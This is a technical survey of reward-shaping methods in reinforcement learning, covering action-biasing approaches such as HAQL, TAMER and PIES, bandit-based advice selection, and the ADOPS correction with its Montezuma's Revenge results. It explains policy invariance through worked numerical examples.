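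The agents finished quickly on the large grid, which is somewhat puzzling. PIES adds up advice over time, so Φ has the same problem with loops as in DPBA, and an agent with a settled Φ should avoid the goal until ξ is almost zero. The best step size for Φ was 0.5, five times the one in the 2015 experiment, so slow learning of Φ is a less convincing explanation here than it was for DPBA. Behboudian and colleagues do not discuss why their agents finished so quickly.

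### Earlier methods that bias the choice of action

The idea of leaving the reward alone predates PIES. Heuristically accelerated Q-learning (HAQL), introduced in 2004, chooses the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ξH(s,a), where H is a heuristic that favours some actions. It uses the ordinary Q-learning update. Bianchi and Costa (2005), in *Uso de Heurísticas para a Aceleração do Aprendizado por Reforço*, argue that a poor heuristic can therefore delay learning but not prevent convergence, provided the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair.

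The program built the heuristic from a simulated robot's exploration, without an expert's help. The robot explored a room of 10 by 10 metres for a few episodes, and the program used its visit counts to sketch a map, then worked backwards from the goal to find which way to move in each cell. In the fifth episode, the first with the heuristic, the robot needed 65 steps on average over 30 training runs, compared with 7,902 for plain Q-learning. Guided exploration should help most in episodes like this, since the unguided robot was still wandering at random.

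*Heuristically Accelerated Reinforcement Learning*, by Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa, gives a formula for how large H must be. For the recommended action, H is the highest Q-value in the state minus that action's own Q-value, plus a small margin. For every other action, H is zero. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the heuristic recommends the first, and the margin is 0.01. Then H is 0.21 for the first action, which raises its total to 1.21, so the agent chooses it. But if the program recomputes H at every step and keeps ξ at 1, the agent always takes the recommended action except when it moves at random, regardless of what it has learned.

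So an agent whose Q-values converge to the right ones may still not act well. Bianchi and colleagues prove that, in deterministic tasks, the heuristic can make the agent choose an action whose value is lower than the best action's, by at most ξ times the range of H (in the simplest version of their rule). This loss disappears only when ξ falls to zero. They mention lowering ξ over time as an option, whereas PIES makes it part of the method.

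The TAMER framework takes its advice from a person who watches the agent and presses a button for approval or disapproval. The program fits a model Ĥ(s,a) that predicts this feedback, and the basic agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways of passing such a model on to a Sarsa(λ) agent in mountain car. The most effective, now called action biasing, added the weighted prediction to Q only when the agent chose an action, and multiplied the weight by 0.98 after each episode. This is very close to PIES, which came ten years later. A method now called control sharing was almost as effective. In it, the agent took the action Ĥ rated highest with a probability that shrank over time.

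Q-values that started at zero made untried actions look better than the recommended ones, as they had on the 2003 grid. Knox and Stone got better results by starting the values at about −120.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, added cart-pole and compared the four best methods more closely. One of them, Q augmentation, adds the prediction Ĥ to Q in both the action rule and the update. They show that this is equivalent to look-ahead advice with Ĥ as the potential when the problem is finite and the action rule depends only on differences between values. On both tasks, action biasing and control sharing collected more reward than Q augmentation, while adding Ĥ directly to the reward did worst overall. Knox and Stone conclude that advice works better the more directly it affects the choice of action and the less it affects the update.

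This is the closest to a direct comparison of look-ahead advice with a temporary preference, but it was not quite fair. The weight on the advice stayed constant in Q augmentation and faded in every other method. The agents also used an approximate value function, with which a fixed potential can leave a lasting error. Part of the gap may therefore be due to the fading rather than to where the advice entered.

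PIES differs from TAMER mainly in how it interprets the advice. Behboudian and colleagues call TAMER's model myopic because it predicts only the immediate feedback, and they regard a learned sum of future advice as more general. Knox and Stone assume that a human trainer has already considered an action's long-run effects, so the feedback resembles a Q-value more than a reward. If they are right, adding up the feedback counts the future twice and wrongly makes loops attractive. PIES is better justified when the advice is a reward for single steps, some of which are worth taking only because of the later advice they lead to.

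The 2012 paper also describes an alternative to a fixed schedule, in which a trainer could step in at any time. The program increased the weight of Ĥ in situations similar to those in which the trainer had recently given feedback, then let that weight decay when the feedback stopped. Both action biasing and control sharing outperformed plain Sarsa(λ), but with three runs per condition the results were not statistically significant. Behboudian and colleagues left to future work the similar idea of learning ξ from the quality of the advice, perhaps separately for different parts of the task.

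### Choosing when to follow the expert

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the schedule with a choice at the start of each episode. The agent follows either Q, learned from the task reward, or Φ, now learned from the advice without a minus sign. The episode's task return measures how well the choice worked. This makes the problem a two-armed bandit, which is a repeated choice between two options with unknown payoffs.

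Standard bandit methods assume that the average payoff of each option stays the same. Here the payoff from following Q rises as the agent learns, so a mediocre expert can look better for a long time. Satsangi and Behboudian illustrate this with two options. One always pays 0.5 on average, and the other starts at 0 and improves by 0.01 each time the agent picks it, up to a ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.75, the improving option overtakes the constant one after about 50 tries, but its average over all past tries doesn't pass 0.5 until about 110. An ε-greedy method that picks at random one time in ten would at first try the improving option once in twenty episodes, so it would need over 2,000 episodes to reach that point. The experiment lasted 1,000, and the ε-greedy method stayed with the constant option.

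They propose three algorithms, none of which ever discards Q:

- LPIES ("lazy") picks Q or Φ with equal probability until the average past return from Φ is lower than that from Q. It then drops Φ for good.
- RPIES ("racing") also picks with equal probability, but drops Φ only when an optimistic estimate of its future returns falls below a pessimistic estimate for Q.
- UPIES picks whichever has the higher optimistic estimate, including a bonus for the option it has tried less often.

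The optimistic estimates come from a small neural network that predicts an option's return from the number of times the agent has picked it. Its weights cannot be negative, so the predicted return never falls as the agent picks the option more often. The program averages the predictions over the remaining episodes and adds a margin for uncertainty. The pessimistic estimate requires no network. It is the average of past returns minus a margin, which is a safe lower figure if returns can only rise.

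RPIES and UPIES depend on two assumptions that Satsangi and Behboudian call strong. The expected return from an option must never fall as the agent uses it, and it must not depend on how often the agent has used the other option. The second assumption conflicts with the method's purpose, because good advice speeds up learning precisely when Q improves from episodes in which the agent followed the expert. The margins also treat successive network estimates as independent, although the program computes those estimates from largely the same data.

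In the two-option test, UPIES settled on the better option with all four ceilings, two below 0.5 and two above. A version without the restriction on the weights was erratic because a run of unlucky outcomes could make it predict a decline.

The next test was a 20 × 20 grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a penalty of 0.1 per step. When the advice pointed towards the goal, all three algorithms learned faster than an unadvised agent. When it pointed directly away from the goal, LPIES stopped following it almost at once, and the other two recovered after being misled briefly. A third, "friendly" expert led the agent to a nearer exit worth only 5. The ε-greedy method kept following this expert. UPIES found the real goal almost as quickly as an agent without advice, and RPIES took longer.

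For cart-pole, the expert was a neural network that had already learned the task, and the agent received an advice reward of 0.1 whenever it chose the same action as the expert. All three algorithms beat the unadvised agent, and UPIES did best because it followed the expert more than half the time. Satsangi and Behboudian tested only UPIES on the video game Pong, which the agent learned from the screen image, and UPIES needed fewer episodes than the unadvised agent. They did not run the original PIES on any of these tasks, so it is not known how much the bandit improves on a fixed schedule with a mid-range C.

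## Correcting shaping rewards whose total depends on the action

The methods described so far protect the optimal policies by removing the advice's effect on the comparison between actions. They cancel the advice, compensate for it in the action rule or, like PIES, fade it out. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether this is necessary. Shaping changes the optimal policies only if it changes which actions rank highest, so the total shaping return could differ between actions and still leave the optimal policies unchanged. Unless a source is named, the numerical examples and calculations in this section are derived from the definitions, not taken from a published paper.

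Suppose a state has three actions, each of which ends the episode. Actions A and B are worth 5 and C is worth 3. Shaping rewards of 2 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C raise these values to 7, 7 and 6. C gets the largest shaping reward but is still the worst action, and A and B are still equally good. A potential that depends only on the state would have to add the same amount to all three.

### Two conditions for policy invariance

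Now change the shaping rewards to 2, 1 and 5. The sums become 7, 6 and 8, so C overtakes the better actions and B falls behind A. Forbes and colleagues state two conditions that rule out these failures. Both must hold in every state and at every time step:

- All policies that are optimal for the task still have equal values when the shaping rewards count as well.
- Every action that is suboptimal for the task has a strictly lower shaped value than the optimal actions.

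Together, the conditions are equivalent to policy invariance. They include the time step because many shaping rewards depend on the agent's history. The condition on ties must cover all optimal policies because two policies can earn the same task reward but collect different shaping rewards.

Policy invariance is stricter here than most users need. Suppose A and B are both optimal for the task and C is not. If shaping puts B behind A and leaves C behind both, the set of optimal policies has changed, but an agent that always picks A loses no task reward. The condition on suboptimal actions prevents the loss of task reward. It resembles the action-gap condition for look-ahead advice under the plain greedy rule, but it applies to any shaping reward.

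### Safe rewards that are not potential-based

Forbes and colleagues also prove that some safe shaping rewards do not have the potential-based form. Their counterexample is F = R, a shaping reward that repeats the task's own reward. This doubles every return, so the ranking of policies cannot change.

This proof uses "potential-based" in a narrow sense. In the 2024 paper that introduced PBIM, a method described below, Forbes and colleagues pointed out that almost any shaping reward is a difference of successive potentials if the potential at each step is defined as minus the discounted shaping rewards still to come. The narrow sense adds their earlier condition that the discounted total of the shaping rewards from the current step onward must not depend on the current action. With F = R, this total is the task return, which at the fork is 1 for the good exit and 0.5 for the poor one. The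 rewards alone determine the total, so no other choice of potential can remove the dependence.

These examples are consistent with the second half of the 1999 theorem, by which only the potential form is always safe. Setting F = R only multiplies the reward by a positive constant, which the theorem allows. The three-action example is not a multiplication, but it relies on knowing what each action is worth, whereas the theorem concerns a designer who assumes nothing about the task. As Bahrpeyma puts it in an August 2026 review, no other form is guaranteed to be safe for all transition dynamics.

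For example, suppose the fork also has an action "wait", with no task reward and a shaping reward of 0.2. If waiting ends the episode, it is worth 0.2 in total, which is less than the 1 for the good exit, so the bonus doesn't change the optimal policy. If waiting returns the agent to the fork and γ is 0.9, waiting once and then taking the good exit is worth 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, so the bonus does change the optimal policy. A designer who doesn't know where "wait" leads can't tell whether the bonus will change the optimal policy.

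For a known task, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, had already described every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies. They considered ordinary rewards, which depend on the state, the action and the next state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the idea more simply. One may pick any new value ψ(s) for each state, then adjust the rewards in any way that fits those values and keeps the same actions best. In symbols, the average of

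new reward + γψ(s′)

must equal ψ(s) for every optimal action and be less than ψ(s) for every other action. In the first version of the three-action example ψ is 7, and the totals of 7, 7 and 6 satisfy this. Forbes and colleagues extend the idea to rewards that depend on history and, more importantly, turn it into a procedure for repairing a reward that fails the test.

### The ADOPS correction

The procedure is ADOPS, short for action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping. It starts from any shaping reward F and adds a correction F₂, which is zero wherever F is already safe. The calculation keeps task values and shaping values apart. V_E and Q_E are the values of the state and the action in task reward, V_I is the state's value in shaping reward, and Q_I′ is the shaping return expected from the next step onwards. ADOPS compares

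shaped value of the action = Q_E + F + γQ_I′

with

benchmark = V_E + V_I.

If the action is worse than the state's value for the task (Q_E < V_E), the correction is

F₂ = min(0, benchmark − ε − shaped value),

where ε is a very small positive number. This lowers the shaping reward if the action would otherwise reach the benchmark, and does nothing if the action is already below it. If the action is at least as good as the state's value (Q_E ≥ V_E), the correction is

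F₂ = max(0, benchmark − shaped value),

which raises the shaping reward if the action would otherwise fall short.

Forbes and colleagues first define an ideal version that uses the true optimal values. In this version V_I is the largest shaping return that any optimal policy for the task can collect. With shaping rewards of 2, 1 and 5 in the three-action example, V_E is 5 and V_I is 2, so the benchmark is 7. With ε = 0.01, the corrections are:

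| Action | Task value | F | Sum before | F₂ | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 6 | +1 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 8 | −1.01 | 6.99 |

C keeps 3.99 of its shaping reward of 5, because the correction removes only enough of the designer's hint to keep C worse than A. However, C is now worse by only 0.01, compared with 2 in the original task, and a learner with noisy estimates could easily miss such a small difference. A larger ε would give a wider margin.

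The ideal version raises a reward only to restore a tie between best actions. If a state has a single best action, that action sets the benchmark, so its reward is never raised. Suppose the shaping reward at the fork is −2 for the good exit and 0 for the poor one. The benchmark is then 1 − 2 = −1. ADOPS keeps the penalty on the good exit and lowers the poor exit's total from 0.5 to −1.01.

The correction also solves a problem that the 2003 action rule could not. In an earlier example, a bare bonus of 1 for the good exit made "go" look worth 2 instead of 1, so it wrongly ranked above "stop", which was worth 1.5. At the fork, this bonus is harmless, and ADOPS leaves it unchanged. In the start state, "go" exceeds the benchmark of 1.5, so ADOPS adds −0.51 to its reward. This lowers the shaped value of "go" to 1.49, and the agent correctly stops.

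### Using a critic's estimates

An agent that knew the optimal values would not need shaping. The practical version of ADOPS therefore uses a critic to estimate the values of the agent's current policy, separately for task reward and shaping reward. V_E is now an average over the actions the agent takes, so the correction separates actions that are better than the agent's current behaviour from those that are worse.

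Suppose the fork has a misleading bonus of 1 on the poor exit, and the agent currently takes that exit four times out of five. V_E is then 0.6 and V_I, counting the bonus before correction, is 0.8, so the benchmark is 1.4. ADOPS raises the good exit's shaped value from 1 to 1.4 and lowers the poor exit's from 1.5 to 1.39. The good exit is now ahead by 0.01, whereas with the bonus alone it was 0.5 behind. In this version, the upward correction both restores ties and supports good actions that the agent rarely takes.

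The practical version can also leave a misleading bonus in place temporarily. Suppose three actions are worth 5, 4 and 0, and the agent picks each equally often, so V_E is 3. The action worth 4 is above that average, so ADOPS will not lower its reward, however large its bonus. A bonus of 2 raises its value to 6, above the best action's 5. ADOPS starts to lower its reward only when the agent's average rises above 4.

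Forbes and colleagues prove that the practical version leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, assuming the training algorithm executes only "stable" policies once it has converged. The fork shows why they need such an assumption. If the agent always takes the poor exit, V_E is 0.5, V_I is 1 and the benchmark is 1.5. The poor exit is exactly at the benchmark, and ADOPS raises the good exit to 1.5 as well, so the exits tie and nothing in the rewards makes the agent switch. If the agent takes the good exit even occasionally, V_E rises above 0.5, the poor exit counts as worse than average, and the good exit moves ahead by ε. Whether a real training algorithm avoids such suboptimal policies therefore depends on how it explores.

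The guarantee also needs accurate estimates, which may be the harder requirement. Suppose the designer correctly gives the good exit a bonus of 1, but the agent has always taken the poor exit and its critic still values the good exit at 0. V_E is 0.5 and V_I is 0, so the benchmark is 0.5. The good exit's estimated shaped value is 0 + 1 = 1, but its true shaped value is 2. ADOPS treats it as a bad action with too much bonus and cuts the bonus to 0.49. A mistaken critic can therefore remove advice where it is most useful, on actions whose value the agent does not yet know.

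### PBIM and GRM, which repay the shaping reward later

Forbes and colleagues had already published two conversions for novelty bonuses and other shaping rewards that do not fit the usual potential form. The first, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), is the correction mentioned under look-back advice. It cancels all the shaping rewards at the last step of the episode. The second, a normalized version, also subtracts the recent average from each reward so that the last step does not always bring a large penalty.

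Forbes and colleagues' generalized reward matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when to subtract each shaping reward, provided that the program subtracts it exactly once and never before adding it. PBIM is the special case in which all the subtractions happen at the end of the episode.

Look-back advice, with the correction for the last action, is another special case, in which each repayment comes one step after the bonus. This suggests a trade-off for the whole family. An immediate repayment cancels the bonus, while a later one gives the agent longer to respond to the bonus before it learns about the repayment. But if a bonus of 1 is repaid d steps later, the repayment must be γ⁻ᵈ. At γ = 0.99, that is 1.1 after 10 steps, 2.7 after 99 and about 23,000 after 999. Each of these repayments is worth exactly 1 when discounted back to the step of the bonus, so the theory holds for any delay,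 but a neural network still has to learn from the undiscounted number.

PBIM worked well in short episodes. Forbes and colleagues tested it on DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus rewarded the agent for visiting positions it had rarely visited in the current episode. With the largest bonus they tried, normalized PBIM converged after 1.26 million training steps and then averaged 51.2 steps per episode. With the uncorrected bonus, the agent converged after 6.07 million training steps and then averaged 62.0 steps per episode. Neither PBIM without normalization nor an agent with no bonus converged.

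With a smaller bonus and γ = 0.99, however, the agent without a bonus ended up with the shortest routes, and the agent with the uncorrected bonus converged fastest. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in an easy environment the agent can learn about the final repayment before it solves the task, and then stop responding to the bonus too early.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues compared all these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that gives points only after long sequences of correct moves. Researchers widely believe that agents need a novelty bonus or something similar to learn it. The shaping reward was random network distillation (RND), which trains one network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the agent sees them more often.

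Besides ADOPS, they tested a combined method called ADOPES. It starts with the uncorrected bonus and phases in the ADOPS correction, because the critic's estimates are much better late in training than at the start. One variant also began with the bonus at half strength.

| Method | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RND, uncorrected | 20 | the baseline |
| PBIM | 1 | never scored, with or without normalization |
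| GRM | 10 | worse than RND (p = 0.009 with normalization, 0.031 without) |
| PIES | 20 | good at first, then fell and did not recover |
| ADOPS | 20 | better than PIES (p = 4.4 × 10⁻⁵) |
| ADOPES | 20 | better than RND (p = 0.038) and PIES (p = 2.4 × 10⁻⁶) |
| ADOPES, half strength | 20 | better than PIES (p = 6.4 × 10⁻⁵) |

PBIM failed because of the penalty at its last step, which grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Episodes of this game are long, and Forbes and colleagues estimate the penalty at about 10¹⁹. Learning from a penalty that large pushes the agent's action probabilities toward 0 or 1, so the agent stops exploring. They ran PBIM far fewer times than the other methods, but this explanation doesn't depend on how those runs happened to turn out.

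PIES faded the bonus to zero by the halfway point of training. Its scores dropped sharply as that point approached, and Forbes and colleagues conclude that PIES can either preserve the optimal policy or benefit from the bonus, but not both. They describe PIES as shrinking the coefficient of the shaping reward. If their program faded the bonus within the reward, it differed from the 2020 version, which never puts advice in the reward. The result would then be better evidence about withdrawing a novelty bonus in general than about advice in the action rule. They also report only one schedule, and a slower fade might have done better.

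There is strong evidence that ADOPES beats PIES, but weaker evidence that it beats plain RND. All three ADOPS variants scored higher on average than RND, but Forbes and colleagues report a significant difference only for ADOPES (p = 0.038). This result would not be significant if the usual threshold of 0.05 were divided by three, to 0.017, to account for the three variants that could have succeeded.

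Forbes and colleagues added the half-strength variant because PIES did well early on, and they thought its fading bonus might have passed through a better strength than the standard one. If so, the standard bonus was too large for this game, and part of the benefit of any correction could come from shrinking the bonus. Running plain RND at half strength would test this directly.

These results come from one game and one kind of bonus. The experiment did not test a designer's advice about which actions to take, although ADOPS could use such advice because it accepts any shaping reward. The action bonus would not need a potential or a special rule for choosing actions. As with the earlier Atari results, high scores cannot confirm policy invariance. A small task with known values and deliberately bad advice, like the 2 × 2 grid that exposed the flaw in DPBA, would test policy invariance directly.

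### How the 2026 review classifies the methods

Bahrpeyma's review sorts shaping methods by the strongest guarantee that has survived later scrutiny. The top class is for methods that preserve the optimal policies exactly under their stated assumptions. It includes ADOPS, for which the review lists convergence to stable policies as an assumption. PBIM and GRM are also in this class, but the review marks GRM's claim as unverified because the paper is a preprint. PIES is one class lower because it recovers the optimal policy only in the limit. DPBA is in the bottom class, for methods with no such guarantee, although its 2015 paper claimed the top-class guarantee.

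The review describes its top class in two ways, and ADOPS fits only one of them. One passage explains the class as a proof about potential-based rewards, which would exclude ADOPS. Another also accepts any other form that provably preserves the optimum, so ADOPS qualifies. The review also calls the baseline in Montezuma's Revenge "unshaped exploration", but those agents did receive a shaping reward, the uncorrected RND bonus.

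Bahrpeyma warns that belonging to the top class does not certify a method's implementation with neural networks. This warning matters more for ADOPS than for a fixed potential, because ADOPS computes its correction from the same estimates that the corrected reward helps to train. The review found no general result on whether such feedback loops are stable. ADOPS also appears to have no published replication or critique so far.
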